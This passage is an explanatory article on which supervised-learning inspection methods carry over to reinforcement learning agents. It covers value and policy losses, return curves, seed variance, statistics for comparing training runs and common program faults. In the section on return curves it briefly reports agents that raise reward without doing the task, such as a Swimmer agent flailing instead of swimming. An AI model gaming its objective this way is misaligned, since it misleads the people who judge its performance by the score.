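# Debugging and inspecting reinforcement learning agents: which methods carry over from supervised learning

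## How a reinforcement learning agent differs from a supervised model

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and receives a number called the reward after each action. It learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. A supervised model instead learns from a labelled dataset, such as photographs that someone has labelled "cat" or "dog". A training procedure adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the labels.

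Most tools for finding out what a network has learned, or why it has failed to learn, were developed for networks trained on labelled datasets. Loss curves plot the network's error over training. Saliency maps show which parts of an input affect an output, and probes are small models that read a quantity from the network's internal activations. Engineers now apply these tools to reinforcement learning agents as well. Whether the results mean the same thing for an agent depends on how its training differs from supervised training.

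### The learning loop

A wheeled robot in a maze with one exit is an example of a reinforcement learning agent. Reaching the exit brings a reward of 1, and every other step brings 0. The state is the full condition of the environment, including the layout of the maze, the robot's position and heading, and which doors are locked. The robot receives only an observation of the state, here the picture from a forward-facing camera. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into a probability for each action (go forward, turn left, turn right). The robot takes one of these actions, the state changes, and the robot receives a reward and a new observation. An episode is one attempt at the maze from start to finish, and a rollout is a recorded stretch of this interaction.

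The robot's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, so the quantity that matters is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99. A final reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the discount favours shorter routes.

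A value function estimates the expected return from a state, V(s), or from taking an action in a state, Q(s, a). If turning left at a junction has an expected return of 0.8, turning right has 0.4, and the current policy picks each half the time, the junction has a value of 0.6. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state, so left has an advantage of +0.2 and right has −0.2.

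The robot does not know these numbers and has to learn them from experience, mostly by way of the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

If the value network estimates the junction's value at 0.5 and the next square on the left at 0.8, a left turn with no reward gives a TD error of 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.5, or about 0.29. This positive error means the junction looks better than the network estimated, so training raises the estimate.

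A TD error can be nonzero even when the estimate is correct. If reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, but the last step leads through a gate that jams half the time and ends the episode without reward, the correct value of that step is 0.5. A network that outputs 0.5 then has a TD error of +0.5 when the gate opens and −0.5 when it jams. The Bellman error, which is the expected TD error for a given state and action, is zero here, and so is the value error, which is the gap between the estimate and the true expected return.

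### DQN and PPO

DQN, the deep Q-network, is one of two algorithms that recur throughout the literature on inspecting agents. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where they trained one network design on seven Atari games from screen pixels. The network takes the last four frames and outputs one value estimate per action. The agent takes either the action with the highest estimate or a random one, and the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. The agent stores every step in a replay buffer, which holds experience from many past versions of the policy (in this paper, the most recent million frames). Each training update uses a random batch from the buffer to move each estimate Q(s, a) towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which includes the network's own estimate for the next step,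 computed with slightly older weights.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns the policy directly. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular on-policy algorithms, which learn from data the current policy has just collected. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the agent first uses its current policy to fill a rollout buffer with new experience. A value network then estimates the advantage at each step. Training makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowering the rest. The agent then collects a new batch.

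What makes PPO "proximal" is a limit on each update. Write ρ for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and A for its estimated advantage. The algorithm then maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

With ε = 0.2, a robot that turned left half the time gains nothing on this batch from raising that probability above 0.6. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because training on one task left the agent far worse than random.

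### Five premises of supervised inspection

An engineer who reads a validation curve or a saliency map relies on a handful of premises, usually without thinking about them.

| Premise | Why it usually holds in supervised learning | What threatens it in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The data are fixed | The dataset exists before training starts | The agent gathers its own data |
| The loss measures the goal | Lower loss on unseen examples means better predictions | Value targets contain the learner's own estimates |
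| The input is complete | The picture shows what the label depends on | The observation shows only part of the state |
| Each example has a known answer | A label comes with every input | Reward arrives late and belongs to no single action |
| A repeated run gives nearly the same result | Only the training procedure involves chance | The environment and the agent's exploration add more |

Supervised datasets sometimes violate these assumptions too, for example when photographs are mislabelled or scans are too blurred to diagnose. Those are faults to repair, whereas in reinforcement learning such violations are a normal part of training.

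A reinforcement learning agent's behavior determines its training data, which in turn change its behavior. Early in training, the maze robot rarely leaves its starting corridor, so nearly all of its data show that corridor. Once it learns to get out, the data show junctions. Mnih and colleagues describe how samples from the left-hand side dominate training when moving left looks best, and how the data switch when the preference switches to the right. Their replay buffer reduces this effect by mixing experience from many past policies, but the mix still changes as new steps overwrite the oldest ones. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly discusses replay under the heading of an "approximate" version of the usual assumption that samples are independent and come from one distribution. PPO has no replay buffer. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging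 Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, add that an agent that explores badly never collects the data it needs, and that an agent that reaches new places may have to revise its estimates for old ones. Because the data change during training, a report that "the error on the training data fell by half" may compare errors on two different datasets.

The loss is an even worse guide. Suppose the robot has never found the exit, so every reward has been zero, and its value network outputs zero everywhere. Every TD error is then zero, and so is the loss, although the robot has learned nothing. This can happen because the target includes the network's own output, whereas supervised targets, as Mnih and colleagues point out, are fixed before learning begins. Their training signal also differed from the game score, because they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative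 reward with −1 to keep the scale of errors similar across games. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

Policy losses are even less reliable as a measure of performance. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimisation in its Spinning Up course, explains that the "loss" of a basic policy-gradient method has the same gradient as expected return only at the current weights and on data from the current policy. After one gradient step, a lower loss on the same batch does not guarantee a higher return. The chapter recommends watching average return and ignoring the loss.

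Partial observability means that the current observation lacks something the best action depends on. In Murphy's example of a maze, a picture of a door could come from many different places, and the best action may differ between them. An engineer can easily cause this problem by accident. In their Atari work, Mnih and colleagues saved computation by letting the agent see only every fourth frame. This made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible because of the rate at which they blink, so the team had to use every third frame for that game.

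The usual remedies are to feed in several recent frames or to use a recurrent agent, whose network carries a memory from one step to the next. In principle the agent could track a probability for every state it might be in and act on those probabilities, but Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable", so working agents use approximations. Both remedies make the agent harder to inspect. If the robot turns left at a door because of something it passed ten steps earlier, analyzing only the current picture won't reveal the reason.

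A reinforcement learning agent also has no labels showing which actions were correct. If the robot wanders for forty steps, reaches the exit and receives a single reward of 1, no label records which turns deserve the credit. In Atari games, an action and its reward can be thousands of steps apart. Algorithms use an estimate in place of a label, a TD target in DQN or an advantage in PPO, and this estimate changes during training. At the junction described above, turning left had an advantage of +0.2 when the policy chose left half the time. Once the policy always turns left, the value of the junction is 0.8 and the advantage of turning left is zero, even though left is still the better turn.

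### How much repeated runs differ

Researchers have measured the fifth premise more directly than the others. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained each agent 100 times per task, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. They measured the spread between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the possible range of scores. In their supervised experiments, which included the standard image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10, the spread never exceeded about 5%. For PPO, it averaged 29% over 21 simulated control tasks. It was 20% for SAC, which learns from a replay buffer, and 12% for TD-MPC, which also uses a learned model of the environment. For DQN on five Atari games, it was 17%.

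The image sets are easy, which may make supervised learning look better than it is. The scores also average the return over all of training, so a slow start lowers a run's score. But slow starts do not explain the PPO figure, because its spread was 33% over the last 100,000 steps. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of PPO runs failed while others did well. The failed runs fell outside the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean.

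Fixing the random seed can make training runs repeatable. On a hovering task in *GzDRL* (2026), a training system built on the Gazebo robot simulator, five runs with the same seed produced identical network weights at every checkpoint. Five runs with different seeds had final returns with a standard deviation of 7% of the mean. A fixed seed lets an engineer replay a bug exactly, but runs with that seed don't show how training would turn out with another.

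Measuring an agent's performance reliably takes more training runs, each with a different random seed, than most people do. In the safety benchmark *CRAX* (2026), the half-width of the 95% confidence interval around the mean score shrank from about 90% of that mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on the reinforcement learning of language models, calculates how many runs are needed to compare two set-ups. The number grows with the square of the ratio of the seed-to-seed spread to the gain. At the spread measured there, detecting a gain of five percentage points takes 16 seeds per set-up, and detecting a gain of two points takes about a hundred.

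A saliency map or a probe describes one trained network. Two supervised networks with equal accuracy may differ internally, but an engineer can assume that both learned the task. With a PPO agent, the engineer first needs to check whether the run being inspected is typical.

### What it means for a method to transfer

A supervised learning method carries over to an agent when the premises needed to interpret its output still hold. Checking gradients for infinite or missing values depends on none of the five premises, so it carries over to every agent. Plotting accuracy on held-out labelled examples requires fixed data and known answers, and the maze robot has neither.

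Whether a debugging method carries over from supervised learning depends on the agent as well as the method. In a board game with every piece in view, the agent receives the complete input, as a supervised model typically does. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of past experience, which serves as a fixed dataset. Freezing a trained policy stops the data from shifting during inspection, but a policy that relies on a camera still receives only what the camera shows. The same saliency method can therefore be sound for one agent and misleading for another.

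Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider (2020) argue in *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* that existing supervised tools do not apply to reinforcement learning, because a supervised model has no effect on its dataset while an agent's behaviour determines what data it collects. Bouchoucha and colleagues believe that many of these tools do apply after adaptation. They carried over checks on weights, gradients and activations, and dropped those on accuracy and labels.

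The positions overlap more than they seem to. Deshpande and Schneider (2020), in *Vizarel*, an earlier account of the same visualisation system, planned to add saliency maps and treated the replay buffer as a proxy for a dataset. Bouchoucha and colleagues accept that the agent's data change as it learns and that the trend of the loss need not follow performance. The two groups disagree mostly about how much of a supervised-learning tool is left once someone has rebuilt it to account for those facts.

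## What loss curves and return curves show

An engineer training an image classifier usually sets aside some labelled photographs and plots the network's loss on them during training. These come from the same source as the training photographs, but the network never trains on them, and their labels never change. The average loss on them therefore estimates the loss on new photographs, and a falling curve means the network's predictions are improving.

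An engineer can hold back data from the maze robot too, by keeping some recorded steps out of training and plotting the average squared TD error on them. This exposes a value network that has memorised its training steps. But the target for each held-out step includes the network's own estimate for the next state, so the curve measures how well the estimates agree with one another. Estimates that agree may still be far from the returns the robot actually gets.

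### Bellman error and value error

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied this problem in its simplest form, where the policy stays fixed and the network only has to estimate its returns. For an estimate Q and true values Q^π, they define the Bellman error ε and the value error Δ as

ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q^π(s, a)

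The definition of ε reverses the order of subtraction used for the TD error in the previous section, which changes only the sign. An engineer can estimate ε from recorded steps, but computing Δ requires the true values, which are usually unknown.

The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γ Q^π(s′, a′)]. If we write Q as Q^π + Δ in the definition of ε, the reward and the true values cancel, which leaves

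ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ E[Δ(s′, a′)]

The Bellman error depends on how the value error changes from one step to the next, so an error that successive states share mostly cancels out.

Two value networks can have the same average absolute Bellman error even when one is 100 times further from the true values. With a discount factor of 0.99, a network that is too high by 100 everywhere has a Bellman error of 100 − 0.99 × 100, or 1. A second network is wrong by only 1 everywhere, with a random sign. Its absolute Bellman error is 0.01 where two successive errors have the same sign and 1.99 where the signs differ, so the average is also 1. With squared errors, which most training programs use, the more accurate network has the higher average, about 2 against 1.

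A network with a smaller value error can also choose worse actions. At the maze junction, left is worth 0.8 and right 0.4. The first network overestimates both by 100, outputting 100.8 and 100.4, so the robot still turns left. If the second network is 1 too low for left and 1 too high for right, it outputs −0.2 and 1.4, and the robot wrongly turns right.

A further problem is that when data are incomplete, the Bellman error can be zero while the value error is arbitrarily large. Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate this with two states. The only action in the first state leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The dataset contains the first step and nothing from the second state onwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a network that outputs 99 for the first state and 100 for the second has a Bellman error of 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0 on the recorded step. Held-out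 data from the same log don't help, because they also lack the transition out of the second state.

To test whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues took a trained policy for each of five simulated robot tasks and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. They then trained value networks on these steps in three ways. Bellman residual minimisation lowers the squared Bellman error directly. Fitted Q-evaluation moves each estimate towards a target from a frozen copy of the network, much as DQN does. The Monte Carlo method fits the measured returns and does not use the Bellman equation. The tasks and policies were deterministic, so there were no chance events like the jamming gate.

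The table gives the final errors of the first two methods. The Bellman error is mean squared, and the value error is a fraction of the average true value.

| Task | Bellman error, residual minimisation | Bellman error, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, residual minimisation | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 38.96 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Hopper | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
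| Walker2d | below 0.01 | 0.05 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Ant | 2.54 | 37.95 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Humanoid | 1.11 | 45.58 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Residual minimisation had the lower Bellman error on four of the five tasks but did not have the lower value error on any task. Its values were typically the least accurate, even though the Monte Carlo networks generally had the highest Bellman errors.

The mismatch grew when the data came from a noisier policy than the one under evaluation. On Humanoid, with the noisiest data, residual minimisation's Bellman error fell sharply to 0.07, but its value error rose from 0.06 to 0.63. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 484 on the same data and a value error of 0.10. An engineer who chose between the two networks by their loss would have picked the one with about six times the value error.

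The two errors are still linked. Applying the relation above repeatedly shows that a state's value error is the discounted sum of the expected Bellman errors from that state onward. The mean absolute value error over the states the policy visits is between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ) times the mean absolute Bellman error. If the Bellman error is zero in all of these states, so is the value error. But for γ = 0.99 these factors are about 0.5 and 100, so the Bellman error only loosely constrains the value error.

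Comparisons between networks trained by the same algorithm were more reliable than these bounds suggest. When Fujimoto and colleagues trained networks by residual minimisation, the correlation between Bellman error and value error was at least 0.74 on all five tasks when measured on the policy's own data, but negative on all five when measured on data from a slightly noisy policy. For fitted Q-evaluation, the correlation on the policy's own data was above 0.7 on four tasks and 0.11 on Humanoid. A lower Bellman error is therefore some evidence of better values if the same algorithm produced both networks and the data come from the policy being evaluated. PPO's rollout buffer roughly meets the second condition, but DQN's replay buffer does not because it includes older experience.

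In ordinary training the policy changes too, so the value loss can rise even as the agent improves. *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a checklist from the machine learning library PyTorch, explains that value estimates start near zero and become wrong as the agent meets rewards it has not seen before. When the maze robot first reaches the exit, its value loss jumps from zero, which looks like a fault on the loss curve even though it is the first sign of success.

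### The policy loss of PPO

PPO maximises the average of ρA, with the clipping described earlier, and training programs usually plot the negative of this average as the "policy loss". At the start of each update the old and new policies are identical, so ρ is 1 and the average is the mean advantage of the actions in the batch. Advantages are measured relative to the policy's own average, so if the estimates are accurate, this mean is about zero whether the policy is good or bad.

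At the junction, a robot that turns left half the time has advantages of +0.2 and −0.2, so the average of ratio times advantage starts at 0. Suppose the update raises the probability of turning left to 0.6. The ratios become 1.2 and 0.8, and the average rises to 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04. The robot then collects a new batch with the updated policy. The advantages are now +0.16 and −0.24, and the average is 0.6 × 0.16 − 0.4 × 0.24 = 0. The policy loss has returned to its starting value, although the expected return has risen from 0.60 to 0.64.

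The policy loss curve stays near zero throughout training. Its small movements reflect the size of each update and the scale of the advantages, which many programs rescale in every batch anyway. The loss can't distinguish a robot that always turns left from one that always turns right, because it is zero for both.

### Return curves

Average return per episode is the obvious replacement for loss, but the curve depends on how the engineer measures it. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, the guide to a popular library of algorithms, points out that returns logged during training understate performance because the agent is still exploring. It recommends regularly pausing training to run 5 to 20 episodes in a separate test environment. It also suggests having policies such as PPO's take their most probable action during these tests, which often raises the score. Under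 partial observability, this can lower the score instead. If two places in the maze look the same but need different turns, a robot that always makes the same choice may go round in circles, while one that chooses at random eventually gets out.

A rising return may also come from unintended behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Swimmer, a task in which a simulated chain of segments should learn to swim. An agent can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve looks like successful training, and only a video shows that it never learned to swim. On Hopper, where a one-legged robot earns a bonus for every timestep it stays upright, one algorithm learned to stay upright until the time limit and little else.

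PyTorch's checklist recommends watching the agent and plotting each component of the reward separately. For example, if a robot earns reward for speed and loses some for wasted effort, its total reward may rise only because it has learned to keep still.

### Predicted value against measured return

A more direct test of a value network is to compare its predictions with the returns that follow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) used this comparison to show that DQN's estimates are systematically too high.

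DQN tends to overestimate values because its target uses the maximum of the estimated action values. Suppose ten actions in a state are equally good and the network's estimates for them have independent, uniform random errors between −1 and +1. The errors average zero, but the highest estimate is too high by 9/11, or about 0.82, on average. Training then passes this excess back to earlier states, where the maximum in their targets can add to it.

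During training, van Hasselt and colleagues ran the agent at regular intervals for 125,000 steps and averaged its highest value estimate in each state. After training, they ran the best policy and measured the actual discounted return from the states it visited. If the estimates were unbiased, the two numbers would match at the end of training. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 Atari games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates were so high that they plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the game scores fell as the estimates rose.

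To reduce DQN's overestimation of action values, Double DQN picks the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the older copy that DQN already keeps for its targets. Training became much more stable on those two games, and the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player's score is 100%. Since Double DQN changes only the target, the improvement is good evidence that overestimation was causing some of DQN's failures. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only partly reducing the overestimation.

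A gap between predicted and actual return doesn't always need fixing. DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its values, because overestimating every action by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. An agent can also predict its return accurately and still fail, like the robot that never finds the exit, which predicts a return of 0 and gets 0. And if the engineer compares only the averages, a network whose predictions are 1 too high half the time and 1 too low the other half will look accurate.

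The two numbers must also refer to the same quantity. DQN learns from clipped rewards, so its predictions are discounted sums of clipped rewards and can't be meaningfully compared with the game score. If a time limit cuts an episode short but the network's prediction includes the rewards that would have followed, the measured return will be too low, and a correct prediction will look like an overestimate.

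### Explained variance

PPO programs often summarise the same comparison in one number. With G for the returns in a batch and V for the predictions, the explained variance is

1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

A value of 1 means the predictions account for all the differences between returns, 0 means they do no better than a constant, and a negative value means they do worse than a constant.

Explained variance ignores constant offsets, so a network whose predictions are all too high by 100 but otherwise perfect scores 1. A perfect network can also score low. At the jamming gate, the correct prediction is always 0.5 and the return is either 0 or 1, so the explained variance over a batch of such steps is 0. If the robot always fails, all returns are equal and the ratio is undefined. Many programs also compute G as the advantage estimate plus the network's own prediction, so a high score is partly the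 result of comparing that prediction with itself.

Missing information in the observation also lowers the number. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents to fetch a ball in a small grid world within 32 steps, for a reward that shrank with every step. The value of a position therefore depended on the time left, which the observation did not include. A value network without memory receives the same observation early and late in an episode, so it can only output an average of the two values. Adding the time to the observation will fix this, but more training will not.

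### Entropy, divergence and clip fraction

These three signals describe the policy's randomness and the size of its updates. Most training programs plot them, and automatic checkers monitor some of them (see the next section).

Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are, as −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. For the robot's three actions, it is at most 1.10, when all are equally likely, and falls to 0 when the robot always chooses the same one. Entropy normally declines as an agent learns. PyTorch's checklist treats a very fast decline as a warning that the agent may stop exploring too soon, and attributes sudden jumps mostly to a badly chosen learning rate, a bug or a flawed task set-up. Low entropy doesn't show whether the policy has settled on good actions, since a robot that always turns right at the junction has the same entropy as one that always turns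 left. High entropy can be harmless when the choice of action makes no difference, such as when two corridors of equal length lead to the exit. In reinforcement learning of language models, a collapse of entropy is a problem in its own right, discussed in the section on those models.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an update moved the policy, by averaging log(p_old / p_new) over actions drawn from the old policy. Henderson and colleagues found a case where it would have been a useful warning. On Hopper, PPO reached an average return of 2,790 with two hidden layers of 64 units, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. The larger network's updates had about 33 times the KL divergence. Henderson and colleagues suggested that a larger network may need a different learning rate or clipping limit.

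Divergence doesn't show whether the agent is getting better or worse, so a large value may come from a quick improvement or a collapse. A value near zero may mean that the agent has mastered the task or that it has never received a reward to learn from.

The clip fraction is the share of actions in a batch whose probability ratio lies outside PPO's limits, which are 0.8 and 1.2 for ε = 0.2. It can jump after a small change in the policy. If an update raises the robot's probability of turning left from 50% to 59%, the ratios are 1.18 and 0.82, and the clip fraction is 0. If the update raises it to 61% instead, both ratios are outside the limits and the clip fraction is 100%, although the divergence rises only from 0.016 to 0.025. The usual count also includes actions on which clipping has no effect. For example, when a bad action has become more probable, PPO's formula keeps the unclipped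 term, so training can still push the probability back down.

An engineer can use all three signals to find out why a return curve has gone flat or dropped, but none of them can replace the curve.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an engineer changes the robot's training method and wants to know whether returns have improved. She trains five agents with each method, and the returns have a standard deviation of 30 within each group. The standard error of each mean is 30/√5, or 13.4. The standard error of the difference between the means is

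√(30²/5 + 30²/5) ≈ 19

With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two methods is plus or minus about 2.3 standard errors, or 44 points. If the new method averages 240 and the old one 200, the data are compatible with no improvement. Detecting a true difference of 20 points four times out of five would take about 36 runs per method.

Henderson and colleagues showed that differences between random seeds can look like differences between algorithms. They trained ten agents on HalfCheetah with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). The exact p-value deserves little weight, because the test covered whole training curves, whose neighbouring points depend on each other. But a reader who saw the two curves under different names would have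 concluded that one algorithm was better. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that Henderson and colleagues' own paper and every deep reinforcement learning paper they reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and recommends calculating the required number in advance.

When a benchmark has many games, researchers must also choose how to combine the scores. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows two to three hours of play per game. Earlier papers had mostly reported the median score over games from three or five runs. When Agarwal and colleagues drew small samples from their 100 runs, the medians varied so much that published figures could be far too high or too low. They estimated that reliable medians would take 50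 to 100 runs.

Since that is impractical for most groups, they proposed the interquartile mean, which pools the scores of all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A single game with extreme scores can dominate a plain mean but not the interquartile mean, which also varies less between samples than the median. To estimate uncertainty, they recommend a stratified bootstrap, which draws runs at random with replacement within each game, recomputes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The reported interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In their tests, this worked well with ten runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

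The interquartile mean suits comparisons over a large benchmark, but it can hide the failed runs that someone debugging an agent needs to find. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a system in which a language model proposes new learning algorithms, includes an example from Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. With the best new algorithm, 8 of 10 runs reached the goal, at a return of about −130, and two failed at −200. The mean was −144.9. The interquartile mean would exclude both failures, because it drops the lowest quarter of runs, and the algorithm would look as if it always succeeded. An ordinary mean over a few runs can also mislead. An earlier set of three runs happened to include two failures and averaged −178.6. If a fifth of all runs fail, about one in ten sets of three runs will contain at least two failures. A plot with one dot per run avoids both problems.

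Picking the best of many candidates also inflated scores in the same system. When its developers retested the winning PPO and DQN variants, the scores fell on seven of nine tasks, because the winners had partly been lucky. Reporting the best point of a training curve has a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues found that the algorithm CURL had appeared to beat DER because CURL's score was a maximum over evaluations. Scored the same way, DER was far ahead.

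More test episodes can't make up for too few training runs. Reveron-Fonseca trained 60 agents on the ball-fetching task and retested each three times to separate test noise from real differences between agents. In the comparison of two network types, test noise accounted for about a quarter of the variation between seeds, and real differences accounted for the rest. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points in the success rate took 11 seeds per type, and detecting a gap of 5 points took 43. Running three tests per agent lowered the 43 only to 36. Yes-or-no verdicts on whether an agent had "acquired" the task were much less reliable. Retesting changed the verdict for 8 of 30 agents, and detecting a 10-point difference in such verdicts would take 93 seeds. These numbers come from one small task and one algorithm, but a pilot study can produce the equivalent for any other task or algorithm.

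Recent practice in reporting variation across runs is mixed. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) reports means and standard deviations over five seeds, as many papers did a decade ago. A standard deviation describes the spread of the runs, but readers often confuse it with the uncertainty of the mean, which is smaller by a factor of √5 here. Bista advises keeping training curves apart from final test results and reporting standard errors, and his sample code multiplies them by 1.96 for a 95% interval. With five runs that interval is too narrow, because the correct factor for a single mean is about 2.8, from Student's t-distribution. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends bootstrap intervals by default and t-based intervals where the scores are suitably distributed.

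Training both methods on the same seeds and analysing the difference for each seed can also make a comparison based on few runs more precise. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example above falls from 19 to 13.4. Pairing does not help if the results are uncorrelated, which can happen because two algorithms that start from the same seed may soon have quite different experience. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) observes that independent seeds remain the usual choice and that few researchers have studied pairing as a deliberate design.

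Some measurements need only one seed. *What Broke & Why* defends a single-run result on how many words a small model could correctly draft for a larger one, because the variation within the run was small enough to bound the error. The book does not extend this defense to claims that one training method beats another. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) stresses that for such claims the training run is the unit of replication, so 200 test questions do not count as 200 runs. A claim about one frozen agent, such as that this robot fails at red doors, needs many test episodes but no second agent.

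Even a gap that survives all these checks may not have the cause the engineer assumed. In Reveron-Fonseca's first experiment, agents with a recurrent memory beat agents without one by 25 percentage points over 30 seeds. Most of that advantage came from knowing how much time had passed, although the result had seemed to show that remembering the scene helps. When he gave memory-free agents the number of the current step as an extra input, their success rate on new maps rose from 65% to 92%, against 95% for the recurrent agents.

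## Small test environments and automatic fault checks

An engineer cannot tell from a poor return curve whether a program has a bug, because the task may be too hard for the algorithm, the seed may be unlucky, or the learning rate may be wrong. Bugs seldom stop a reinforcement learning program, since a wrong formula usually still produces numbers in the right format. The agent keeps acting and training on them, and the only symptom is poor performance.

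Adding mirrored copies of training images, a common habit in image classification, can cause this kind of fault. Mirroring a photograph of a cat does not change its label, but PyTorch's checklist warns that flipping an agent's picture may also flip the action it should take. If the maze robot's program mirrors the camera pictures but leaves the recorded turns unchanged, the mirrored half of the data favours the wrong turn. A comparable bug in a classifier would keep training accuracy below the near-perfect level its engineer expects, but the robot's engineer does not know what return a correct program would have reached by now.

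### The faults developers report

Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues read 329 Stack Overflow posts and 432 GitHub issues for *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021). They found 27 faults specific to deep reinforcement learning and sorted them into 11 types. They then asked 19 developers and researchers which types they had encountered.

| Fault type | Had met it | Called it major and hard |
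|---|---|---|
| Not advancing the environment to its next state | 37% | 5% |
| Missing terminal state | 58% | 5% |
| Not resetting or closing the environment | 63% | 0% |
| Missing exploration | 89% | 63% |
| Badly chosen exploration rate | 89% | 42% |
| Wrong update rule | 89% | 32% |
| Badly chosen frequency of network updates | 84% | 37% |
| Updating the wrong network, or none | 84% | 37% |
| Wrong calculation of gradients | 68% | 16% |
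| Wrong output layer | 47% | 5% |
| Wrong activation function on the output | 58% | 0% |

One respondent accounts for about five percentage points, so small differences between rows mean little.

An agent that doesn't explore can get stuck at a low return. This happened with one developer's DQN program for CartPole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The code always took the action with the highest value estimate. The accepted answer on Stack Overflow added random actions, with a probability that starts at 1 and halves every 30 episodes.

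A program that misses the terminal state computes the wrong value target for the last step of an episode. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step until the pole falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state one step from the fall has a value of 1, and a state with 100 steps to go has a value of about 63. A correct program uses the reward alone as the target for the last step. A program that doesn't check for the end of the episode also adds 0.99 times its estimate for the state after the fall. An estimate of 100 for every state then fits every target, since 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The loss is zero even though the estimates don't distinguish a balanced pole from a falling one.

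A wrong activation function can be harmless on one task but cause failure on another. A sigmoid limits a network's output to the range from 0 to 1. The maze robot's values lie in that range, but a CartPole network with a sigmoid output cannot represent a value of 63.

Developers who use a ready-made library make different mistakes. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) studied 2,787 posts and other records and identified 48 types of fault that can occur even when the library code is reliable. They kept five of the earlier 11 types, renamed a sixth, and left out the rest, for example because a fault arises only when someone writes an algorithm from scratch. The new types include badly designed rewards, which three respondents to the earlier survey had named as a gap, and observations that lack information the agent needs.

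Many of the 48 types are poor choices of settings, which are hard to distinguish from faults. Before the labellers discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.546 on a scale where 1 is perfect and values below 0.667 usually count as unreliable. It rose to 0.926 after they had discussed each case, so the higher score doesn't measure independent agreement.

Their list also includes the opposite of the missing terminal state fault, where the program treats a time limit as a real ending. If CartPole stops after a fixed number of steps with the pole still balanced, this fault reduces the last target to 1, as though the pole had fallen. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on faults where the environment and the training program meet.

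### Probe environments

In supervised learning, engineers often test a new program by checking that it can learn the labels of one small batch, such as ten photographs. A large enough network can memorise ten examples, so a loss that stays high points to a bug in the network, the loss function or the optimiser.

She can do the same with ten of the robot's recorded steps if she computes their targets once and freezes them. This tests the network and the optimiser, but not how the program collects data or computes targets. It therefore won't reveal missing exploration or missing terminal states, since a value network can fit ten wrong targets perfectly.

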